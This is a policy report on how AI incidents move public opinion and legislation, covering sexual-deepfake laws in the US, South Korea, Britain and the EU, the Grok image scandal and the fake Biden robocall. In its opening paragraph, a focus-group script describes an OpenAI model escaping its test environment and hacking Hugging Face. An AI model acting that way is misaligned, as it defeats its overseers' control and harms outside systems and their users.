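A real incident can also make a warning of catastrophe more convincing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to register their reactions to a script. The July script supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had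 not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future risks as scaremongering.

Engagious gives no sample size. The August script also changed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies, including federal testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports from AI companies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If voters in general do the same, campaigners can win support for frontier-risk rules without first convincing people of the extinction risk.

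### Has concern about losing control fallen?

The founder's post also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey cannot measure a fall, so the earlier figure presumably came from another poll, perhaps with a different question.

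Other accounts of the same survey do not describe a fall. Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, cite it in their paper, along with a survey the British government published in 2023, as evidence that concern was "holding steady" at around 60 percent. The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) described concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream. The reported halving is too doubtful to use as evidence that extinction warnings backfire. The evidence better supports the claim that the warnings failed to increase concern, despite years of prominent coverage.

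*From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists three psychological barriers to extinction messages: the difficulty of engaging with a danger unlike anything in one's own experience, avoidance of thoughts about death, and a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth. The post also misdescribes this paper, giving the first barrier as the lack of a hero or victim in the story. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these ideas from general psychology and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

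People may also need less personal connection than the paper suggests. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society. The data are from October 2025, according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, and cover 16 concerns among people in the United States. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried participants most.

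### The case for talking plainly about extinction

People who believe that AI could kill everyone have reasons to say so even if other messages test better, including honesty. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* argued that raising concern is a good goal only if people come to understand something true. A parent who joins a campaign after reading about a suicide linked to a chatbot may learn little about why researchers fear losing control of future systems, and may be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that public pressure could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans.

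There is also some evidence that plain warnings persuade. Hoes and Gilardi changed people's beliefs about catastrophe with five headlines. The founder's post argues against leading with extinction in public, but it credits ControlAI, a campaign group that had a staff of three, with using the extinction argument to get more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators may be a better audience for a complicated argument because they can question the person making it.

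Nuclear weapons are an awkward precedent for those who think stories of concrete harm move people more than warnings of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. They argue that the case differs from AI because viewers knew the images of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The distinction is fair, but it weakens as real AI incidents accumulate.

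On this evidence, extinction is a poor subject for recruiting the general public, but it can persuade people who are willing to listen at length. The advocates' dispute depends heavily on whether people recruited by a concrete harm later support frontier-risk rules, and none of these tests followed people long enough to find out.

### From concern to a legislator's vote

People's reported feelings can be a poor guide to what they do. In their first experiment, Small and colleagues also asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they were. People who read about Rokia gave more money but did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

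People who express concern about AI usually do nothing about it. Majorities tell pollsters they want stronger regulation, but few people join a campaign for it, which Social Change Lab calls a "mobilization gap" in its proposal. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the risk to politics.

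People can also worry about AI but care more about other problems. In Seismic's survey, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, but AI itself ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. AI's ranking may have risen since. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so comparing them does not show how much AI's ranking changed.

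Google searches offer some evidence that incidents turn attention towards policy. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. But searching takes little effort, and Trippenbach and colleagues caution that such spikes do not necessarily lead to lasting political activity.

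Even an active public may not change a legislator's vote. Political scientists who examined nearly 1,800 US policy questions found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while elites and organised interests had much more. Voters may have more influence once an issue could decide elections. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote, but what people tell researchers about their vote may differ from how they actually vote.

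Few experiments have tested messages on legislators themselves, and even the email experiment with state legislative offices did not track votes.

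## How did sexual deepfakes become a federal crime in the United States?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the main federal law against sexual deepfakes. It makes publishing them a crime and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Trump signed it about 19 months after students at two high schools made fake nude images of their classmates. But the Act also covers real images, and campaigners had wanted a federal law on those for years, so it is weaker evidence that incidents lead to AI laws quickly than the timing suggests.

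### What existed before the scandals

An ex-boyfriend leaked a sex video of Paris Hilton in 2003, a decade before the first "revenge porn" law took effect, as Panetta and Mithani note in *‘They sold my pain for clicks’*. Victims and legal scholars, many working through the nonprofit Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, then persuaded nearly every state to punish people who share real intimate images without consent. That meant states could add fakes to an existing offence, as Virginia did in 2019.

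In June 2024, the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, counted 20 states whose laws explicitly covered AI-generated images. More than 40 states now have such laws, though the total depends on whether one includes states that protect only minors. Minnesota has gone further and banned "nudification" technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban, and *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the apps are bad but the law is far too broad.

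Congress had moved more slowly. When it renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it let people sue over real intimate images shared without their consent. Since 2016, members had also been proposing bills to make such sharing a federal crime. The Senate passed one of them, the SHIELD Act, in 2024, but the House never did.

### The cases of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. That month, Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made fake nudes of girls there. Both girls began campaigning publicly. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew about 45 million views before the platform removed it.

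Within days of the Swift images, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on June 18, and an identical House bill followed on July 10, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate advances Salazar’s TAKE IT DOWN Act to protect revenge porn victims*. Cruz held a hearing in Dallas in June, where victims of real and faked imagery asked Congress to pass the bill.

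### Failure in 2024, passage in 2025

The Senate passed the bill on December 3, 2024 by unanimous consent, which any one senator could have blocked. The Congressional Record published the debate under the bill's full name, *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2024). Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had serious reservations about privacy and free speech, but said he did not object because he shared the sponsors' urgency about the victims.

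House leaders put the bill into a large spending package instead of scheduling a separate vote, and released the package on December 17. According to Tech Policy Press, Musk and President-elect Trump publicly opposed the package the next day, and Speaker Mike Johnson replaced it with a shorter one. Axios (2024) reported that the new version, which Trump endorsed, left out the TAKE IT DOWN Act and several other technology measures. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, for reasons that had little to do with its contents.

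Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on January 16, 2025. The Senate again passed it by unanimous consent on February 13, as the Congressional Record shows. This time it had the support of President Trump and of Melania Trump, who had made it part of her "Be Best" campaign. Deseret News (2025) gave the president much of the credit for the bill's progress, noting that House Republican leaders had not held a vote the year before.

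The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Take It Down Act 49 to 1 on April 8. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, tried to attach the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader child-protection bill, but lost 20 to 31. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) reported that the chairman used the Senate's text so that the full House could vote soon after Easter. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate.

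The House passed the bill on April 28 under a fast-track procedure, by 409 votes to 2. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's 2025 entry under the same title, members told stories from their districts. Gus Bilirakis of Florida described a teacher who had used yearbook photographs to make sexual images of his students. Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania spoke about Jack Sullivan, a 20-year-old who killed himself after extortionists threatened to post intimate images of him, though she did not say that AI was involved.

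### What the law does

Federal prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly publishes a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult online without that person's consent, but they must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The offence excludes images on matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually. Older laws cover images that already count as child pornography.

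The law covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, so a crude cartoon would not qualify. The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Conduct | Adult victim | Minor victim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a deepfake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months | 30 months |

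Making and keeping a sexual deepfake is not a crime under the Act. Bilirakis told the House that the Act would have made the Florida teacher's conduct fully criminal, but he mentioned only images the man had created and possessed. On those facts, the Act would probably not have applied.

The removal duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content, as well as those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. Internet access providers and email are exempt. Victims, or people acting for them, must send a signed written request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

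The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. A platform that fails to comply commits a trade violation, not a crime. It can face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The House sponsor, María Elvira Salazar of Florida, went further than the Act when she told technology companies that if they left fake images up, they would be as guilty as the people who made them.

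### Enforcement so far

The criminal provisions took effect when Trump signed the Act, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms. The week before, it had sent reminders to large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026).

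The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. The Act does not ban the tools themselves, so a company could presumably comply by adding a removal process and still sell the tool.

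In September 2026, the FTC's consumer alert *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline. The agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the Act by early December. Six months is a short time to investigate and sue, and the threat of penalties may already have made platforms respond faster. But without figures on removals, it is hard to know whether victims are better off.

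### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Wyden warned in December 2024 that people could use the removal system to take down lawful speech. The Act's text gives some grounds for this worry, because it provides no right to contest a removal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. American copyright law, which uses a similar notice system, includes both protections. The Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith. A company with 48 hours to decide therefore risks a large penalty for wrongly leaving an image up but very little for wrongly removing one.

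Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two House members who voted no, also expected people to abuse the law. President Trump had told Congress in March 2025 that he would use it for himself, because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The remark was partly a joke, but it strengthened critics' fears that powerful people would try to use the Act against unflattering images.

The sponsors' main reply, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*, was that they had drafted the bill narrowly and that the reasonable-person test kept it consistent with the First Amendment. This is a fair answer about the criminal offence, but it does not address Wyden's complaint. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but does not appear in the section on removal.

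Wyden's other concern was encryption. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot find and delete an image inside it. The Act exempts email but does not expressly exempt private messaging, and Wyden feared that providers would have to weaken their encryption to comply. They might have a defence, because the FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply", and a court would have to decide whether that includes failing to delete images a provider cannot see. Wyden regretted that the sponsors had fixed neither problem, though he thought they could have. Encryption advocates were still objecting when the House voted, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025).

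Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, cast the only committee vote against the bill. She criticised the administration more generally, including Trump's recent firings at the FTC. A president who controls the agency may be able to influence which platforms it pursues.

### How much did the incidents add?

Trump signed the bill about 19 months after the school cases and 11 months after its first version. Platforms had another year before the removal duty applied, so a victim in October 2023 would have waited 31 months for the right to demand removal under federal law.

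The criminal part of the Act draws heavily on earlier laws. It takes an offence that nearly every state already had for real images and extends it to fakes, and it uses the definition of an intimate image from the 2022 federal law that lets victims sue. Kingdon's theory predicts this pattern, since the proposal was finished before a problem came along that attracted attention. Campaigners had failed for years to make sharing real images a federal crime, and addressing real images and deepfakes together seems to have helped them succeed.

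The removal duty has a clearer link to an incident. Cruz has often told how Snapchat left the fake images of Berry online for almost nine months, until his office contacted the company. The 48-hour deadline directly addresses that complaint. When the bill passed, Cruz credited Berry, Mani and two other campaigners by name in a statement published by Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. The statement alone is weak evidence of their influence, since a sponsor has good reason to praise victims, but the match between Berry's experience and the removal duty is better evidence.

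It also helped that the bill faced little opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, supported it and praised it as a tailored way to regulate AI. The scandals were just as well known in December 2024, when the bill failed, as in April 2025, when it passed. The biggest change between those dates was that the president and first lady now supported it.

### The DEFIANCE Act

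The DEFIANCE Act grew out of the same scandals and had much the same support, but it has not become law. It would let the person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly disregarded the lack of consent. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue (Semblen, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, 2026).

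The bill would therefore apply to people who make deepfakes as well as those who publish them, and victims would not need to persuade a prosecutor to act. But victims would have to identify the person responsible, and a judgment against a teenage classmate might be worth little. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is more useful to someone who mainly wants the image removed.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming blocked an early attempt to pass the DEFIANCE Act in June 2024, arguing that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a large number of lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill that July, but it lapsed at the end of the Congress. Lummis later cosponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which regulates platforms directly but leaves enforcement to the FTC.

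The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again on January 13, 2026, during an outcry over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Speaker Johnson told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". The House had still not voted on the bill by December 2, even though it had nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties and OpenAI's endorsement.

Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a Politico report in which four people working on the bill said Republican leaders were holding it back to deny a victory to its lead House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who might run for president in 2028. The four were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so their account may be one-sided. But the lead Republican sponsor, Laurel Lee of Florida, said on the record that such a consideration should not prevent a vote. Opposition to the bill's contents does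 not seem to explain the delay. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, called the bill very important but offered no timetable.

Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will lapse for a second time if the House does not vote on it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

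## How did other countries legislate after sexual deepfake scandals?

South Korea's National Assembly toughened its law on sexual deepfakes about a month after a scandal broke in August 2024. Britain and the European Union (EU) both acted after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to mass-produce sexualised images around the new year of 2026. Britain brought an offence into force about six weeks later, but Parliament had already passed it the previous summer. The EU had to write a new rule, a ban on AI "nudification" systems, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

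### South Korea

South Korea had already had a national scandal over sexual abuse on the messaging app Telegram. In the "Nth Room" case of 2019 and 2020, men running chat rooms blackmailed dozens of women and girls into making degrading sexual videos and sold access to the videos. In 2020 the National Assembly made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes for distribution. It also criminalised possessing or watching illegally filmed sexual footage, but not deepfakes.

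In August 2024, journalists reported on Telegram groups where members made and traded fake sexual images of South Korean women and girls. The country's communications regulator held an urgent meeting on August 28, according to a Reuters story in China Daily's *S. Korea to criminalize watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). A parliamentary committee approved a bill to criminalize watching or possessing such images on September 25, and the full Assembly passed it the next day. The main parties were fighting over other legislation, but 241 of the 249 members present voted for this bill, as Daum's *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation* reported. It took effect on October 16.

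In South Korea, anyone who buys, saves or watches a sexual deepfake now faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, about $22,600 (Dawn, *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024). The maximum sentence for making one rose from five years to seven. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute it, according to Outlook India's *South Korea To Criminalise Watching Or Possessing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*.

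The penalty for watching a deepfake is the same one the Assembly set in 2020 for watching illegally filmed footage. In September 2024, legislators copied that offence from one section of the law into the next, much as one would expect from Kingdon's theory.

Congress would find the viewing offence hard to copy. According to GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?*, a full prohibition on sexual deepfakes would probably breach the First Amendment. The federal law that Congress passed punishes only people who publish the images or threaten to.

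### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, which is built into the social network X. Within days, people were using it to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9. With the help of AI, it classified 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

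"Sexualised" covers more than nudity. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 images. It found that 53 percent contained people in "minimal attire" and about 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked it for everyone in places where such images were illegal. X's main restrictions came on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether. A government that can block a service under powers it already has may not need a new law, so a comparison of laws alone will miss some of the fastest responses.

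Nudification apps had been causing scandals in Europe for years, including one over fake nudes of girls in Spain in 2023. Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Grok attracted more attention than any of them. It probably helped that the images appeared in public on a large social network, and that politicians could hold one well-known company responsible, whereas the makers of the earlier apps were mostly small and obscure.

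### Britain

Sharing sexual deepfakes without consent was already a crime in Britain. In February 2025 the House of Lords agreed to an amendment on creating them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, and Parliament passed the act containing the new offences that June. These apply to anyone who intentionally creates or requests an intimate deepfake of an adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. But the offences took effect only after a minister signed regulations to start them, which took months.

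On January 12, 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into Grok. Within hours the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government would bring the law into force, as CARE's *UK to make creating AI non-consensual intimate images illegal* (2026) reported. A justice minister signed the regulations on January 15, and the offences took effect on February 6.

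Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, told Parliament that the government needed time to prepare the criminal justice system. She added in her written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), that a gap of 21 days after signature is standard for new offences. A commentator in the Law Gazette found no meaningful justification for the longer delay and suspected political hesitation. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its *Regulatory Outlook*, attributed the timing of the announcement to public and political concern about Grok.

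The scandal therefore seems to have brought the British law into force sooner without affecting its passage. The law took effect about six weeks after the scandal and a year after the Lords amendment.

The Grok scandal's effect on the law on nudification tools is harder to isolate. The government's earlier proposals would have made individuals criminally responsible without outlawing the AI models that produced the images, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). In December 2025, shortly before the scandal, ministers promised to ban the tools. In January Kendall said the ban would go into the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament and was still there in February. As with the creation offence, ministers already had a policy and a bill when the scandal broke. Britain has since also enacted a rule, similar to the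 American one, requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

### How the EU ban came to share a text with a delay

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, more than a month before the Grok scandal. The package amended the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to make compliance simpler. Its most important change postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, or as safety components in products. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were late, and many member states were late in designating the authorities that would enforce the duties.

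The original omnibus proposal had no ban on nudification. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported that 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission for one on January 15. Spain's government proposed a ban the same month and gave Grok as the reason in La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). The MEPs leading work on the omnibus still left the ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

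The member states' governments also had to approve the omnibus, which gave supporters of the ban some leverage. Germany and Slovakia joined France and Spain in threatening to block the whole package unless it included a ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The governments added the ban to their position on March 10. On March 11, the main groups in Parliament agreed to it, and the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images.

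The omnibus was an attractive way to legislate on nudification because it had a deadline. If the EU had not adopted it by August 2, the high-risk duties would have started on time, which most governments and many companies wanted to avoid. A separate law on nudification would have needed a new Commission proposal and its own negotiations. The AI Act also already listed prohibited practices, so legislators could add two entries.

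Negotiators reached a deal on May 7. Parliament approved it on June 16, and the governments approved it on June 29. The amendments entered into force on July 27, and companies had until December 2 to comply with the ban. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The delay did not affect the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

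The two lead MEPs described the result very differently in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, was proud that it had fought for the ban. Combining the pause with the ban gave each side something to vote for, but support still fell between the two votes. In March, Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

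The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, and the delay had wide support for reasons unrelated to Grok. Public anger about AI produced one narrow prohibition in a text that mostly gave AI companies more time.

### What the EU ban covers

The British and South Korean offences punish people for what they do with images. The EU ban mainly restricts which AI systems companies may offer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not offer a system in the EU if its purpose is to make realistic sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A general image generator is also illegal if two conditions hold:

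- people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification;
- its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse.

A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

The ban covers only images that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. The regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures in which those parts stay covered. Since so many of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, the ban probably wouldn't cover a good share of the images that provoked it, though other laws may.

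The ban also does little about a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. It covers "deployers", which under the AI Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. National criminal law has to deal with such people, and a 2024 EU directive on violence against women already requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes.

Models that anyone can download are a further difficulty, because people can run them on their own computers. Koever explains that under the new rules, someone who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the altered version. The original developer is not responsible for every misuse, but an authority may struggle to find whoever altered the model.

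### Australia, Denmark and Italy

Australia's August 2024 law makes it a crime to share sexual images of an adult without consent, whether real or fake, with a maximum of six years in prison. The law does not make creating a deepfake a separate offence, but the maximum rises to seven years if the person who shared it also made it. The school case in the state of Victoria, in which fake nudes of about 50 girls became national news, did not prompt the bill, because the government had introduced it days earlier, in early June 2024.

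In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to give people a right over realistic imitations of their face, body and voice, with an exception for parody and satire. The right would let them demand the removal of a deepfake even if it was not sexual.

Italy included its offence in a general AI law passed in September 2025. People who spread deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of someone without consent, and cause that person unjust harm, face one to five years in prison. It too covers more than sexual images, so it could apply to a faked political speech.

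### Why some were faster

| | South Korea | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | August 2024 | Turn of 2026 | Turn of 2026 |
| Legislature's final approval | September 26, 2024 | June 2025, before the scandal | June 29, 2026 |
| Rule applies | October 16, 2024 | February 6, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| What already existed | Offences of making deepfakes and of watching illegal footage | The complete offence, not yet in force | A list of banned AI practices and a bill to amend the AI Act |

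South Korea was the fastest to pass a new law, although it has a separately elected president and the opposition controlled its Assembly in 2024. A parliamentary system, in which the government usually controls a majority in the legislature, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Having a single chamber probably helped South Korea more. In the United States, the House let both of the main deepfake bills lapse in 2024 after the Senate had passed them. Britain has a parliamentary system, but its ministers waited more than seven months to bring an enacted offence into force. The system helped only once they wanted to act, because they didn't need another vote.

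South Korea acted quickly partly because an earlier scandal, the Nth Room case, had produced the offences that legislators extended in 2024. Earlier scandals do not explain the EU's speed. The 2023 Spanish case caused an outcry but did not lead to an EU ban, and when Grok caused a bigger outcry, a bill happened to be open for amendment.

Differences in existing law best fit the order in which Britain, South Korea and the EU acted. Britain only had to bring an offence into force, South Korea had to extend two offences, and the EU had to write a new kind of product rule and give companies time to adapt. The evidence is thin, because all three cases ended in a law. But if the pattern holds, it limits what advocates of frontier-risk laws can learn from these cases, since few legislatures have as much existing law on catastrophic risk to extend.

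### Did the laws reduce the abuse?

South Korea has the most useful figures, but they mostly measure police work. Police arrested 387 people for deepfake sex crimes between January and late September 2024, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024). Police put the full-year total at 682, about four-fifths of them teenagers, so more than 40 percent of the arrests came in roughly the last quarter. Recorded cases rose from 180 in 2023 to about 1,200 in 2024. Some of the increase must be because victims were more willing to report after the scandal, and some may be because there was more abuse. South Korea had already criminalised making deepfakes for distribution four years before the Telegram groups came to light, but the law evidently had not deterred their members.

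xAI restricted Grok before any of the new rules applied. The restrictions followed Ofcom's investigation and Kendall's announcement by two days, so the threat of enforcement may have worked faster than the laws did. xAI also had a great deal to lose, but most of the abuse is on small sites, often based outside the EU, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The study searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six female MEPs. However, it found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight of the 50, and many of the others appeared only in old search results or on pages advertising nudification tools.

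The EU ban has applied for only a few days. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The investigation also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using one of a real person. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The person in the picture did not exist, so the test could not show whether the sites would have stopped a user who lacked consent. Many only ask users to tick a box confirming they have consent, which is unlikely to satisfy the regulation's requirement for reliable proof.

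National authorities do most of the enforcing, and some are better prepared than others. Germany's authority has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, while Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began, according to Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta to explain how they keep nudification tools from spreading through their services. Only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline, and it operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

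## What did the fake Biden robocall change in election law?

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, ruled that an existing law on robocalls applied to AI voices. Congress did not pass a law on election deepfakes that year, but sixteen more states did, although legislators in several states had been working on bills before the call.

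### The call

The voice used one of Biden's favourite expressions, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their votes for November. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed it on a Saturday morning to a New Orleans magician, who made the recording the same day with software from ElevenLabs. The recording cost $150.

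Kramer also faked the caller ID, making the calls appear to come from the phone of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was encouraging people to write in Biden's name. Kramer had asked a calling company for about 25,000 calls, and it placed 9,581 on the Sunday evening. He later said he had sent the message to 5,000 people, so the number who heard it is uncertain.

Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but said the campaign knew nothing about the calls. Kramer described them as a warning about the dangers of AI. In a radio interview that the FCC quotes, Kramer said that without the calls "these regulations would have never changed".

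### How the FCC acted within weeks

The FCC was already examining AI robocalls before the Biden call, which counts against Kramer's claim. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In November 2023, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls and said that cloned voices appeared to fall under the act. On January 16, 2024, five days before the Biden call, 26 state attorneys general wrote in support of that reading.

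The FCC's commissioners adopted the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on February 2, and it took effect when the agency released it on February 8. Nobody had yet publicly identified Kramer. The ruling notes that no commenter opposed its conclusions. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks gave the New Hampshire call as his first example of the harm, so the incident may well have led the FCC to decide sooner, though it would probably have made the same decision anyway.

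The agency could move quickly because it was only interpreting a statute and created no new duty. It had already collected comments and needed only a majority vote of its commissioners, while a bill needs approval from both chambers of Congress and the president.

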